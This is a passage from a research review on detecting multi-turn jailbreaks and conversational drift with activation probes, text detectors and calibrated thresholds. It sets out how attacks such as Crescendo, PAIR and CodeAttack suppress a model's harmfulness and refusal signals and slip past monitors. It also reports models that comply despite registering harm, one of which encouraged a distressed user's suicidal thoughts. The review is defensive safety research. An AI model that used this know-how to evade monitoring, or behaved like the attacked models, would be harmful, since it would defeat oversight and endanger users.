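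The false-alarm rate was also too high in AgentDojo, where the monitor that read the last token flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) at a threshold meant to flag at most 10%. That threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so the expected number of false alarms was about four. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores, even though the agent and the software were the same.

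The results for high-stakes inputs are less damaging than they look. With only 69 harmless cases for calibration, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be set at their highest score, and it flagged just 0.7% of harmless test cases. A developer with thousands of harmless cases could use a lower threshold and catch more harm. More data would help less with refusals, where Gao had 372 calibration cases. Dropping the 95% confidence requirement there raised the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

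A probe with a higher AUROC can also be a worse alarm. In one experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the range where at most 10% of harmless cases are flagged. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The training method is therefore unreliable, but the experiment shows that detection can improve while AUROC falls.

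### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold can meet a false-alarm limit on the calibration data and still exceed it later. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless cases. About half of these thresholds flagged more than 5% of new harmless cases.

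Their remedy is to limit the probability of choosing a bad threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The most cautious threshold that the data offer is the highest score among *m* harmless calibration cases. This threshold is too low only if all *m* cases happened to miss the top α of harmless scores. One case misses it with probability 1 − α, and *m* independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − α)^*m*. This must be at most δ:

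$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. When α and δ are both 5%, the probability is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59, so the minimum is 59. If δ stays at 5%, the minimum is 29 harmless cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

With these minimums, no calibration case can score above the threshold. More data allows a lower threshold. For instance, with 93 cases and a 5% limit, the monitor can set the threshold at the second-highest score.

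ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, which is below the minimum. That number gives 91% confidence in a 10% false-alarm limit, so no threshold satisfied Gao's rule. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so it raised no false ones.

A monitor can meet the minimum and still detect nothing, because a probe that outputs random numbers can satisfy the formula as easily as a good one. The calibration cases must also be independent, so 60 turns from six conversations do not count as 60 cases. As with conformal calibration, new conversations must resemble the old ones, and the limit applies to harmless conversations as a whole, not to each subject or group of users. In AgentDojo, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the workplace chat service Slack.

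### What activations can add to the text

The sceptics' other argument is that activations contain nothing that is not already in the text. Let *O* be everything the model has read and written so far, *A* its activation and *Y* the outcome that the monitor is trying to predict. The model's weights are fixed, so the activation is a function of the text, *A* = *f*(*O*). The proof then takes two lines:

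$$\text{Once } O \text{ is known, } A \text{ is fixed, so } I(Y;A\mid O)=0.$$

$$\text{Any rule } h \text{ that uses } A \text{ is also a rule that uses } O\text{, because } h(A)=h(f(O)).$$

Here *I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) is the information that *A* adds about *Y* once *O* is known. The best possible monitor that reads the text must therefore be at least as good as the best one that reads activations.

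The proof applies only if the text monitor receives everything the model has processed, including hidden instructions, tool results and any private reasoning. A monitor that receives only the visible dialogue may lack information that the activations contain. The best possible text monitor might also have to run a copy of the monitored model. For example, a classifier without access to the model's weights would have to learn to imitate the model to predict whether it will refuse.

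Supporters of probes can accept the proof and reply that what matters is efficiency. A small probe reuses the monitored model's own computation, so it may detect what a text classifier would need more data or computing power to find. Patel and Wang made an early version of this argument in *Activation Monitoring* (2024), reporting that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, including at low false-positive rates.

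The evidence on how much data probes need is encouraging but incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes learned from limited data about as efficiently as a text classifier with 1 billion parameters, and more efficiently than one with 8 billion. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with enough such examples it outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But they did not fine-tune the text classifiers on the same extra examples, and doing so might have helped them just as much.

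Drifting conversations are rare, so a probe may have to learn from few harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Pairing these with many negative examples, instead of an equal number, raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. The study did not compare probes with text classifiers, and spam is much easier to define than gradual steering of a conversation toward harm.

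*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with simple text classifiers, both trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of prompt, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier based on words or characters. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROCs fell to 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Detection at a fixed threshold fell much more than AUROC did, since a probe threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench.

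In other tests, counting words works almost as well as reading activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained and tested word-count classifiers on the same data as probes for malicious requests, and accuracy was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. A high probe score therefore means little unless a simple text classifier does poorly on the same data.

Gao measured how many more cases a monitor caught when it combined activations with the text, which is the comparison that matters most for an alarm. The table shows the gain in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where the estimate is above zero.

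| Setting | Text monitor used | Gain, 5% limit | Gain, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | word-based features | 26.5 (15.3 to 42.7) | 7.6 (−1.9 to 22.1) |
| Refusals | word-based features and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter model | 10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) | 4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) |
| AgentDojo | word-based features, task details and forecasts by the same model | −2.6 | 0 |

For high-stakes inputs, the text monitor caught 37.8% of cases at the 5% limit, and adding activations raised this to 64.2%. Some of the refusal requests had appeared in the training data, but with those requests excluded, the gains were still 8.3 and 3.4 points. In AgentDojo, the monitor with activations missed one of the two harmful cases that the text monitor had caught at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit, both monitors caught the same cases.

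The largest gain came against the weakest text monitor. This fits the argument that activations mainly save effort, although the settings differ in too many other ways to prove that the monitor's weakness explains the gain. Recording the activations took at most 0.07% more time in Gao's measurements, while the text monitor for AgentDojo needed a second language model twice the size of the agent's own. A probe that adds nothing to such a monitor could still be worth using in its place if it catches nearly as much. In AgentDojo, at the 10% limit, the last-token probe alone caught 20 of the 38 harmful cases and the text monitor caught 22.

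### Detectors that read only the text

Some text monitors use no language model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, scores each user turn by searching for fixed patterns, such as a demand that the model switch to an unrestricted mode. Each category of pattern has a weight, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights of the matching categories, capped at 1.

The next step is to combine the turns, and Corll proves that a weighted average is a poor way to do this. If every turn has the same score *s*, the weights cancel:

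$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{s\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s.$$

If every turn in a conversation scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the user persists, so it never reaches an alarm level of 0.7. This is true however much extra weight the average gives to later turns.

Corll's alternative starts from the highest score so far and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45 \times \frac{\text{turns with a match}}{\text{all turns}} + \text{bonuses}.$$

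The bonuses are 0.15 for each additional pattern category, 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three consecutive turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The total cannot exceed 1, and the alarm level is 0.7. Four turns that all score 0.5 for the same category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which triggers an alarm. One turn that scores 0.3 among three harmless ones gives 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.41, which is below the alarm level.

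The formula solves only part of the problem, because the share of turns with a match is an average. Twenty turns at 0.5 give 0.95, the same score as four such turns, whereas a CUSUM would keep growing. Harmless turns also lower the score. Two turns that both score 0.3 give 0.75 and trigger an alarm, but if two harmless turns come first, the score is only 0.525. Of the 54 attacks that the method missed in testing, 15 had harmless opening turns that lowered the share.

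The method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. These figures overstate its performance, because Corll assembled almost all the attacks from known jailbreak sentences in the categories that the patterns cover. On two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous language, it caught no attacks. One of these datasets contained attacks that escalate gradually, so the detector does not work against the gradual steering that a drift monitor most needs to catch.

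A detector has to represent meaning to recognise such attacks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the security company Zscaler and trained on about 100,000 conversations. A small language model turns each message into a summary vector. A second network then compares up to 24 of these vectors with one another, and can also use individual words from any message.

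The researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Same message encoder, with vectors averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as a classifier | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |

The version that averages the message vectors did much worse on both measures, which is evidence for Corll's objection to averages. The advantage over Claude is harder to interpret, because the detector was trained on many of the attack types in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues also generated about 55% of the test attacks but only about 15% of the harmless conversations, so the detector may partly be detecting the style of generated dialogue.

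The benchmark also contains far more attacks than ordinary traffic would. Attacks made up 42% of the test conversations, and 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 3% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The detector could then do little more than select conversations for further checks.

The results also don't show that the detector can give early warning. It produces a result only after processing everything up to the user's last message, and by then the assistant may already have given harmful answers. Hu and colleagues describe how to run it after every turn, but they tested it only on whole conversations. None of the detectors they compared was an activation probe, so it is also unknown whether this detector or a probe would detect drift first.

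These text detectors fit Xie's preference for scores based on the visible record. A developer with that preference would first build the best text monitor the budget allows. The developer would then add a probe if the two together catch more harmful conversations early enough at the same false-alarm rate, or switch to the probe if it alone catches about as many for less money.

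## Do the internal signals move before the harm?

A probe can warn of harm only if the activations change before the harm happens. CUSUM and the learned detectors can make better use of a weak signal, but they can't create one. Most of what researchers know about these signals comes from experiments on refusal, most of which used single requests.

### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a direction in activation space controls refusal or merely accompanies it. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed one candidate direction for every combination of layer and marker token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a small validation set without otherwise disturbing the model.

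Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the chosen direction from their activations largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This is causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy alone can't provide. But the models mostly refused the harmful requests and mostly answered the harmless ones, so the direction that separates the two groups could represent the harm in the request, the decision to refuse it, or a mixture of both.

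Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to answer questions that are too vague and to do things the model can't do. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

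A monitor that follows a single refusal direction may therefore react to things unrelated to harm. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, an activation that moves two units along one of them also moves one unit along the other. A vague question could raise the score this way.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Changing the model's activations affected refusal much less when its original reasoning stayed in place than when it could write new reasoning. Whether the model refuses seems to depend on both its activations and its written reasoning, so a score read at the end of the user's message would miss whatever the model adds while it reasons. The study covered only one small model, but many current systems also reason before they answer.

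### Registering harm and complying anyway

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by reading harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two resulting directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The position matters because, of the tokens they examined near the end of the prompt, only the last token of the instruction showed clear clustering by harmfulness.

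Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone don't show how the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The correct answer for a harmful request was now a word of agreement instead of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

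The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, because a direction that merely promotes negative words would also promote "No". When a LessWrong reader pointed out that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work at this shallow level. The result for the harmfulness direction matters more for monitoring, because that direction affects what the model answers about harm even when the answer is the opposite of a refusal.

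A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still comply. With some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. Zhao's team built Latent Guard, a detector that checks whether an activation is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3.

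Other attacks do weaken the harmfulness signal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, an earlier study of single-turn attacks, successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks: DAN, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions; PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task.

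| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | intact | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | reversed | active | strong |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

According to *HARC*, the signals return in the reply too late for the model to change course. This matters less for an external monitor, which can cut a reply off partway. But a monitor that reads only the end of the user's message could miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Both attacks suppress the harmfulness signal at that point, which contradicts any general claim that the signal survives jailbreaks.

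### Which signal to monitor

A monitor meant to catch gradual steering should still favor the harmfulness signal over the refusal signal. In a conversation that ends in harm, the model did not refuse, so its refusal signal was probably weak when an alarm would have been most useful. When the refusal signal is strong, the model will probably refuse even without a monitor.

Refusal is more useful as a second score. High harmfulness with low refusal suggests that the model is about to answer a harmful request, the case that most needs an alarm. If both are high, the model will probably refuse on its own. Low harmfulness with high refusal suggests an unnecessary refusal, or a request that the model can't carry out.

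Some evidence favors the refusal signal over the harmfulness signal. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a refusal signal and a version of Latent Guard from the same examples, then tested both on new harmful requests and on mathematics problems. Latent Guard missed many of the harmful requests, while the refusal signal separated the two groups more consistently. One reason may be that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, as Zhao and colleagues found, while refusal directions are more alike. A harmfulness probe may therefore need training examples from every category it has to cover.

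The comparison also favours refusal because the harmful requests were mostly direct ones, which models usually refuse. In another test, Kwon and colleagues put one harmless exchange on a related topic before each of 200 harmful requests. The share that activated the refusal signal fell from 93.0% to 89.5%, or seven fewer requests. This suggests that the added context did little to weaken the signal, but the final request was still openly harmful. Someone who steers a conversation gradually may never send such a request.

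A harmfulness score read at the last token of a message can depend on which token that is. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of an instruction's final token explained how far the instruction projected onto the harm direction. In a conversation, the score might jump because one message ends with a full stop and the next with a question mark. In one check, the paper removed this effect by subtracting the average projection for each final token, and a monitor could do the same.

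### A harmful reply that looks harmless

Two studies of multi-turn attacks have examined how these signals change as a conversation develops, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B. In one attack, the user asks how the Finns defended themselves in the Winter War and, three messages later, how they made an improvised weapon. The researchers also attacked a version of the model with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that changes the activations of harmful replies so much that the model can't continue them. In earlier tests by other researchers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against this version only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against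 this version and 64.2% of the time against the original model.

To see why, the researchers trained a small neural network to classify reply tokens as harmful or harmless, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. It classified at least 99.7% of test tokens correctly for both models. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets.

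They then applied the classifier to the final replies of five successful attacks they had carried out by hand. They ran each reply through the model several times, first with only the last user message before it, then adding more of the earlier conversation each time. The share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as the history grew, usually most sharply when they added the first earlier exchange. With the full conversation in place, the classifier labeled most of the reply's tokens harmless. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content, the share classified as harmful rose again.

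Every point on the falling curve describes the same final reply with a different amount of history, so the curve does not show a signal fading from turn to turn. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on single exchanges can classify a harmful text as harmless when the model's context also includes the steps that led up to it. It does not show what a probe would have found at the earlier turns.

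In some of the attacks, part of the effect came from the model's own earlier replies. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model from attending to them, the classifier sometimes rated more of the final reply as harmful, but in other cases it made little difference. Several acceptable answers on a subject may therefore make the model's next one look acceptable too.

The study covers one attack family and two versions of one model. It has no harmless multi-turn conversations for comparison, so the scores might fall as any conversation gets longer. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the classifier may have picked up some other difference between its training data and the attacks.

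### A harmfulness signal that grows

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) attacked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different developers, using Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through fictional people connected with it, and X-Teaming writes a plan and then carries it out turn by turn. Each attempt lasted up to ten turns.

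They computed several harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics. One came from goals sent as single messages. Another came from the last turns of full conversations about the same goals, which were attacks for the harmful goals and ordinary dialogue for the harmless ones. They then measured how well each direction separated new attacks from new harmless conversations, using 50 other goals of each kind.

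The separation was weak in early turns and substantially better in middle and late turns, especially for the direction taken from final turns. This trend was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez show the AUROCs for the three stages only in a bar chart, without values, so readers cannot calculate a detection delay from the text. Each bar is the median over eight layers. The middle and late layers did best, so a monitor that read one well-chosen layer might do better than these medians.

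Their abstract places the growing separability at the end-of-turn token, where Zhao's team had found that models encode refusal. But according to the methods section, they take the harmfulness directions from the last token of the user's message, just before the end-of-turn token, and use the end-of-turn token only to compare successful attacks with failed ones. The main result therefore rests on the last token of the message, which fits Zhao's account of where models encode harmfulness.

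Husieva and Alvarez also tested the signal with the earlier conversation removed, leaving only the latest message. The AUROC generally fell, so the signal reflects more than the wording of that message. This supports reading activations from the whole conversation instead of scoring messages one at a time.

The paper finds that harmfulness is only weakly aligned with refusal, but its "refusal" direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks at the last turn. An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it gives a useless answer. The finding therefore shows that a direction marking harmful conversations poorly predicts which attacks will succeed. A monitor based on harmfulness would also flag attacks that would have failed, which is a tolerable error.

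A larger concern is the choice of harmless conversations. The harmful and harmless goals used to compute the directions share topics, but those used for testing do not. The harmful test goals include smuggling ivory and breaching government computer systems, while the harmless ones include cooking a turkey and explaining why Napoleon invaded Russia. As an attack moves from an innocent opening towards its real subject, even a detector that recognises only topics can more easily distinguish it from a conversation about turkey. Comparing attempts to get help smuggling ivory with conversations about how customs officers find it would have been a much harder test.

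### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | the final reply | the end of the user's message |
| Reference | single exchanges | single messages and final turns of conversations |
| What changes | the amount of history before one reply | the stage of the conversation |
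| Measure | share of tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary | AUROC against harmless conversations |
| Attacks | five, by hand, from one family | automated, from three families |

The evidence for the obvious explanation, token position, is mixed. Zhao's team found the clearest harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, which would favour Husieva and Alvarez's choice of position. But in *HARC*'s single-turn attacks, signals that were weak in the prompt returned during the reply. If Crescendo worked like DAN or PAIR, Bullwinkel and colleagues should have found a strong signal in the final reply. Position may well matter, but on this evidence it does not explain why they found a weak one.

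Differences in the reference data explain more of the disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier, trained only on single exchanges, failed on Crescendo. Husieva and Alvarez found a milder version of the same problem, since their direction from single messages was less consistent than the one from final turns. Cosine similarity between directions computed from different attack families was also low to moderate, and the X-Teaming direction was especially different. A probe for gradual steering therefore needs multi-turn training examples, preferably from several kinds of attack. But the AUROC generally rose over the conversation even for the direction from single messages, so the reference data can't explain the whole disagreement.

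The rest could come from the comparison class. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether harmful replies fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while an AUROC measures how often an attack scores higher than a harmless conversation at the same stage. Both findings can be true of the same scores. In the invented example below, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a boundary learned from single messages lies at zero.

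| | Early turn | Late turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless conversations | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Mean score, attacks | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Attacks above the boundary | 21% | 16% |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The attacks look slightly more harmless as the conversation goes on, but the harmless conversations shift much further in the same direction. The two groups therefore move apart, even though fewer attacks cross the boundary set using single messages. This could happen if long conversations of any kind differ from single messages.

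The threshold would then have to depend on the turn. In this example, a threshold of 0.645 flags 5% of harmless conversations at the early turn, but the same threshold catches only 5% of attacks at the late turn. Lowering it to −1.355 for the late turn catches 64% of attacks there and still flags only 5% of harmless conversations. No threshold helps much at the early turn, where flagging 5% of harmless conversations catches only 7% of attacks.

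We don't yet know whether real scores behave like this, because Bullwinkel and colleagues had no harmless conversations to measure. Finding out would require running both probes on the same attacks and on harmless conversations about the same topics, at both token positions and at every turn.

The studies also differ on the effect of pasting an entire conversation into one user message. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier gave nearly the same results as before, but Husieva and Alvarez's AUROC generally fell. The different token positions might explain this, since removing the boundaries between turns could affect the end of a prompt more than the text of a reply. Until someone checks, it is safer to train a probe on conversations in their original format than on transcripts pasted into one message.

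### Drift away from the assistant persona

The harmfulness and refusal signals both describe requests, but a conversation that drifts unplanned toward harm may not contain a harmful request. A user in distress, for example, can confide in a chatbot for an hour without asking for anything forbidden. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a signal that describes the model's own behaviour. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, and the researchers measured how closely the activations match that role.

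They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions in 275 other roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a lawyer. They averaged the activations over the reply tokens for each role and did the same for the model's default behaviour. The axis is the difference

$$v = \bar a_{\text{assistant}} - \bar a_{\text{roles}}.$$

A high projection onto *v* means the model is behaving as it usually does. Unlike with the other scores discussed here, a lower projection is more suspicious.

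The researchers then had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, so it doesn't depend on one model's style.

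A model's position on the axis also correlates with harmful replies one turn later. Lu and colleagues used role instructions and unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening turns at different points along the axis, then separately asked 440 harmful questions after each one. The correlation between position in the opening turn and the rate of harmful replies in the next was between *r* = 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Harmful replies were very rare when the opening reply was near the assistant end.

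This is one of the few direct measurements of a signal that precedes harm, but it was made with assigned roles, not in the therapy or philosophy conversations. Distance from the assistant also gives little information about which character the model has taken on. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. An alarm based on distance alone would interrupt many harmless stories and games, and probably many supportive conversations with distressed users.

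The model's position on the axis mostly follows the user's latest message, rather than building up slowly inside the model. Lu and colleagues used a small language model to summarise the meaning of each user message as a vector. These vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The position can still fall steadily over a conversation if the user's messages become steadily more emotional or insistent, but a text monitor could then detect much of the same change.

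A projection that follows the latest message can also recover. In one case study, the user began by telling Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and the projection fell as the model gave unethical answers. After the user asked a series of ordinary practical questions, the projection returned to its normal range, and the model refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. A running total such as path length would have kept rising even as the risk seemed to fall.

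In conversations with simulated users in distress, the projection fell more slowly, over many turns, with no such recovery. Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at first, then claimed a special bond with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, the model recognised the distress. The same intervention cut harmful replies to a set of role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on capability tests. The axis therefore has some causal influence on behaviour. The distress conversations show a long decline of the kind a change-point test could detect, but they are selected examples with no measured lead times or false-alarm rates.

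### Is the signal early enough?

The evidence is much better for stopping a harmful reply than for warning several turns ahead. An alarm at the end of a user's message, before the model replies, has a lead time of zero turns but can still prevent the harm. Husieva and Alvarez took their late-turn results at this point in the conversation. If those results hold up against harmless conversations on similar topics, a probe trained on multi-turn attacks could be useful even if it gives no earlier warning.

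Husieva and Alvarez suggest that models may encode a conversation as harmful well before the final successful attack. The better separation in middle turns is consistent with this, but they graded only the final reply for harm, so earlier replies may already have been harmful. In one of the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues published, the model outlined the forbidden instructions at turn five of seven, and the last two turns only removed the warnings and added detail. An alarm at turn six would have come before the final reply but after the first harmful one.

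The strength of the signal matters as much as its timing. In the earlier calculations, CUSUM took about 31 turns to detect drift with the weakest probe and 3.3 with the strongest. Husieva and Alvarez's attacks lasted ten turns at most. Weak early evidence would add little in so short a conversation, so a timely alarm would need strong scores by the middle turns. Kulkarni's learned detector fits this pattern, since it warned early far more often when attackers spent longer on the intermediate steps.

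Some attacks cannot be detected from their opening. If an attacker and a history student begin with the same question about the Winter War, the model's activations are identical and no probe can tell the two users apart. Better training data can help only once attackers start to write differently from ordinary users.

A monitor that stores its scores outside the conversation can sometimes use evidence that the activations have lost. When a model refuses a message, Crescendo removes that exchange from the conversation and tries another wording, so later activations contain no trace of the failed attempt. People can do much the same in chat applications that let them edit and resend a message. The monitor can still count the refused attempts, which may come several turns before the one that works.

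## Does the detector recognise harm or something that goes with it?

Attacks in a test set usually differ from the harmless conversations in other ways besides harm. They may be longer, use different words, cover other topics or come from another source. A detector that relies on any of these differences can score well in the test and then fail in use, where a conversation's length, for example, may not indicate whether it is harmful.

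### Length

*PsychoPass* shows how much conversation length can distort a result. The study ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns each on four language models. An attack stopped as soon as an automatic judge decided it had succeeded, which happened in 69.6% of cases. The researchers turned every message into a vector and measured the path these vectors traced, including its total length, the distance between its ends and the timing of unusual jumps. Two simple classifiers used these measurements to tell successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.991.

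Failed attacks always lasted the full eight turns, while successful ones lasted 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the inputs left the AUROC at 0.991, because the path length supplied almost the same information. A live monitor can't use a conversation's final length, because at turn three the conversation could still end there or continue to turn eight.

The researchers then took the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and kept only the first six turns of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they assumed normally distributed scores and converted each AUROC into a separation in standard deviations,

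$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 3.35 for an AUROC of 0.991 and 0.74 for 0.70. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared separations add up, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. The split is rough, because the two figures come from different samples. Only about one successful attack in eight lasted six turns, so the second figure describes unusually slow successes.

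Given only the first two turns of these conversations, the better classifier had an AUROC of 0.61. At its default threshold, it flagged 59% of the attacks that later succeeded and about 38% of those that later failed. The opening turns therefore helped to predict the outcome, but only weakly. This may have little to do with steering, because the success rate ranged from 48% to 81% across the four target models, and the classifier could have improved its predictions by recognising the style of the model that was replying.

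*PsychoPass* provides only indirect evidence about activation probes because it uses text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate method computes from the words of each message without using the activations of the model under attack. The study also includes no harmless conversations. Its AUROC measures how well a detector separates successful attacks from failed ones, so a detector that gave every attack the same high score would get 0.5. The text filter Llama Guard 4's score of 0.49 on the first two turns therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the geometric classifier at recognising attacks. The results also don't show how many ordinary users either detector would interrupt.

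Any detector that adds up movement has the same problem as path length, because each turn can increase the total but never reduce it. Suppose that every conversation, harmful or harmless, moves 5 units per turn. The path length at turn *t* is then 5(*t* − 1), and an alarm that triggers above 40 stops every conversation on turn 10. CUSUM avoids this steady growth because harmless turns tend to lower its sum.

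Dividing the path length by the number of steps stops it from growing with the conversation, but the result still depends on how long the conversation is. If the steps in harmless conversations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 5 units and a standard deviation of 1, the average step exceeds 6 in about 8% of two-step conversations but almost never in fifteen-step ones, because averaging more steps reduces the variation. An alarm on the average step would therefore mostly interrupt short conversations. Comparing each conversation only with harmless ones at the same turn removes both effects.

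Activation probes can benefit from a similar shortcut, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) shows for a task unrelated to harm. Its probes detect whether a user has supplied enough information to answer a question. In the paper's 423 conversations, the user reveals one detail per turn, so early turns usually have too little information and late turns have enough. Probes trained on these conversations reached AUROCs of about 0.93, but only 0.76 to 0.86 when the researchers compared conversations at the same turn number. A classifier based on the words of the user's messages did as well as the probes overall.

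In data on gradual steering, too, early turns are labelled harmless and late turns harmful. Part of a probe's AUROC could therefore come from tracking how far the conversation has progressed. Kamiński and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the signal would remain if harmful and harmless examples were compared at the same turn.

### Wording and data source

*False Sense of Security* tests whether probes for malicious requests detect harm or the way people phrase harmful requests. The researchers trained classifiers on last-token activations from models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, usually using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each classifier. The table gives the range of results across models and training sets. "Cleaned" prompts keep the grammar of harmful prompts but replace the dangerous content, so a request to make a bomb becomes a request to make bread.

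| Test prompts | Correct answer | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | both | over 98% |
| HarmBench, absent from training | harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, absent from training | harmful | 0.4–43% |
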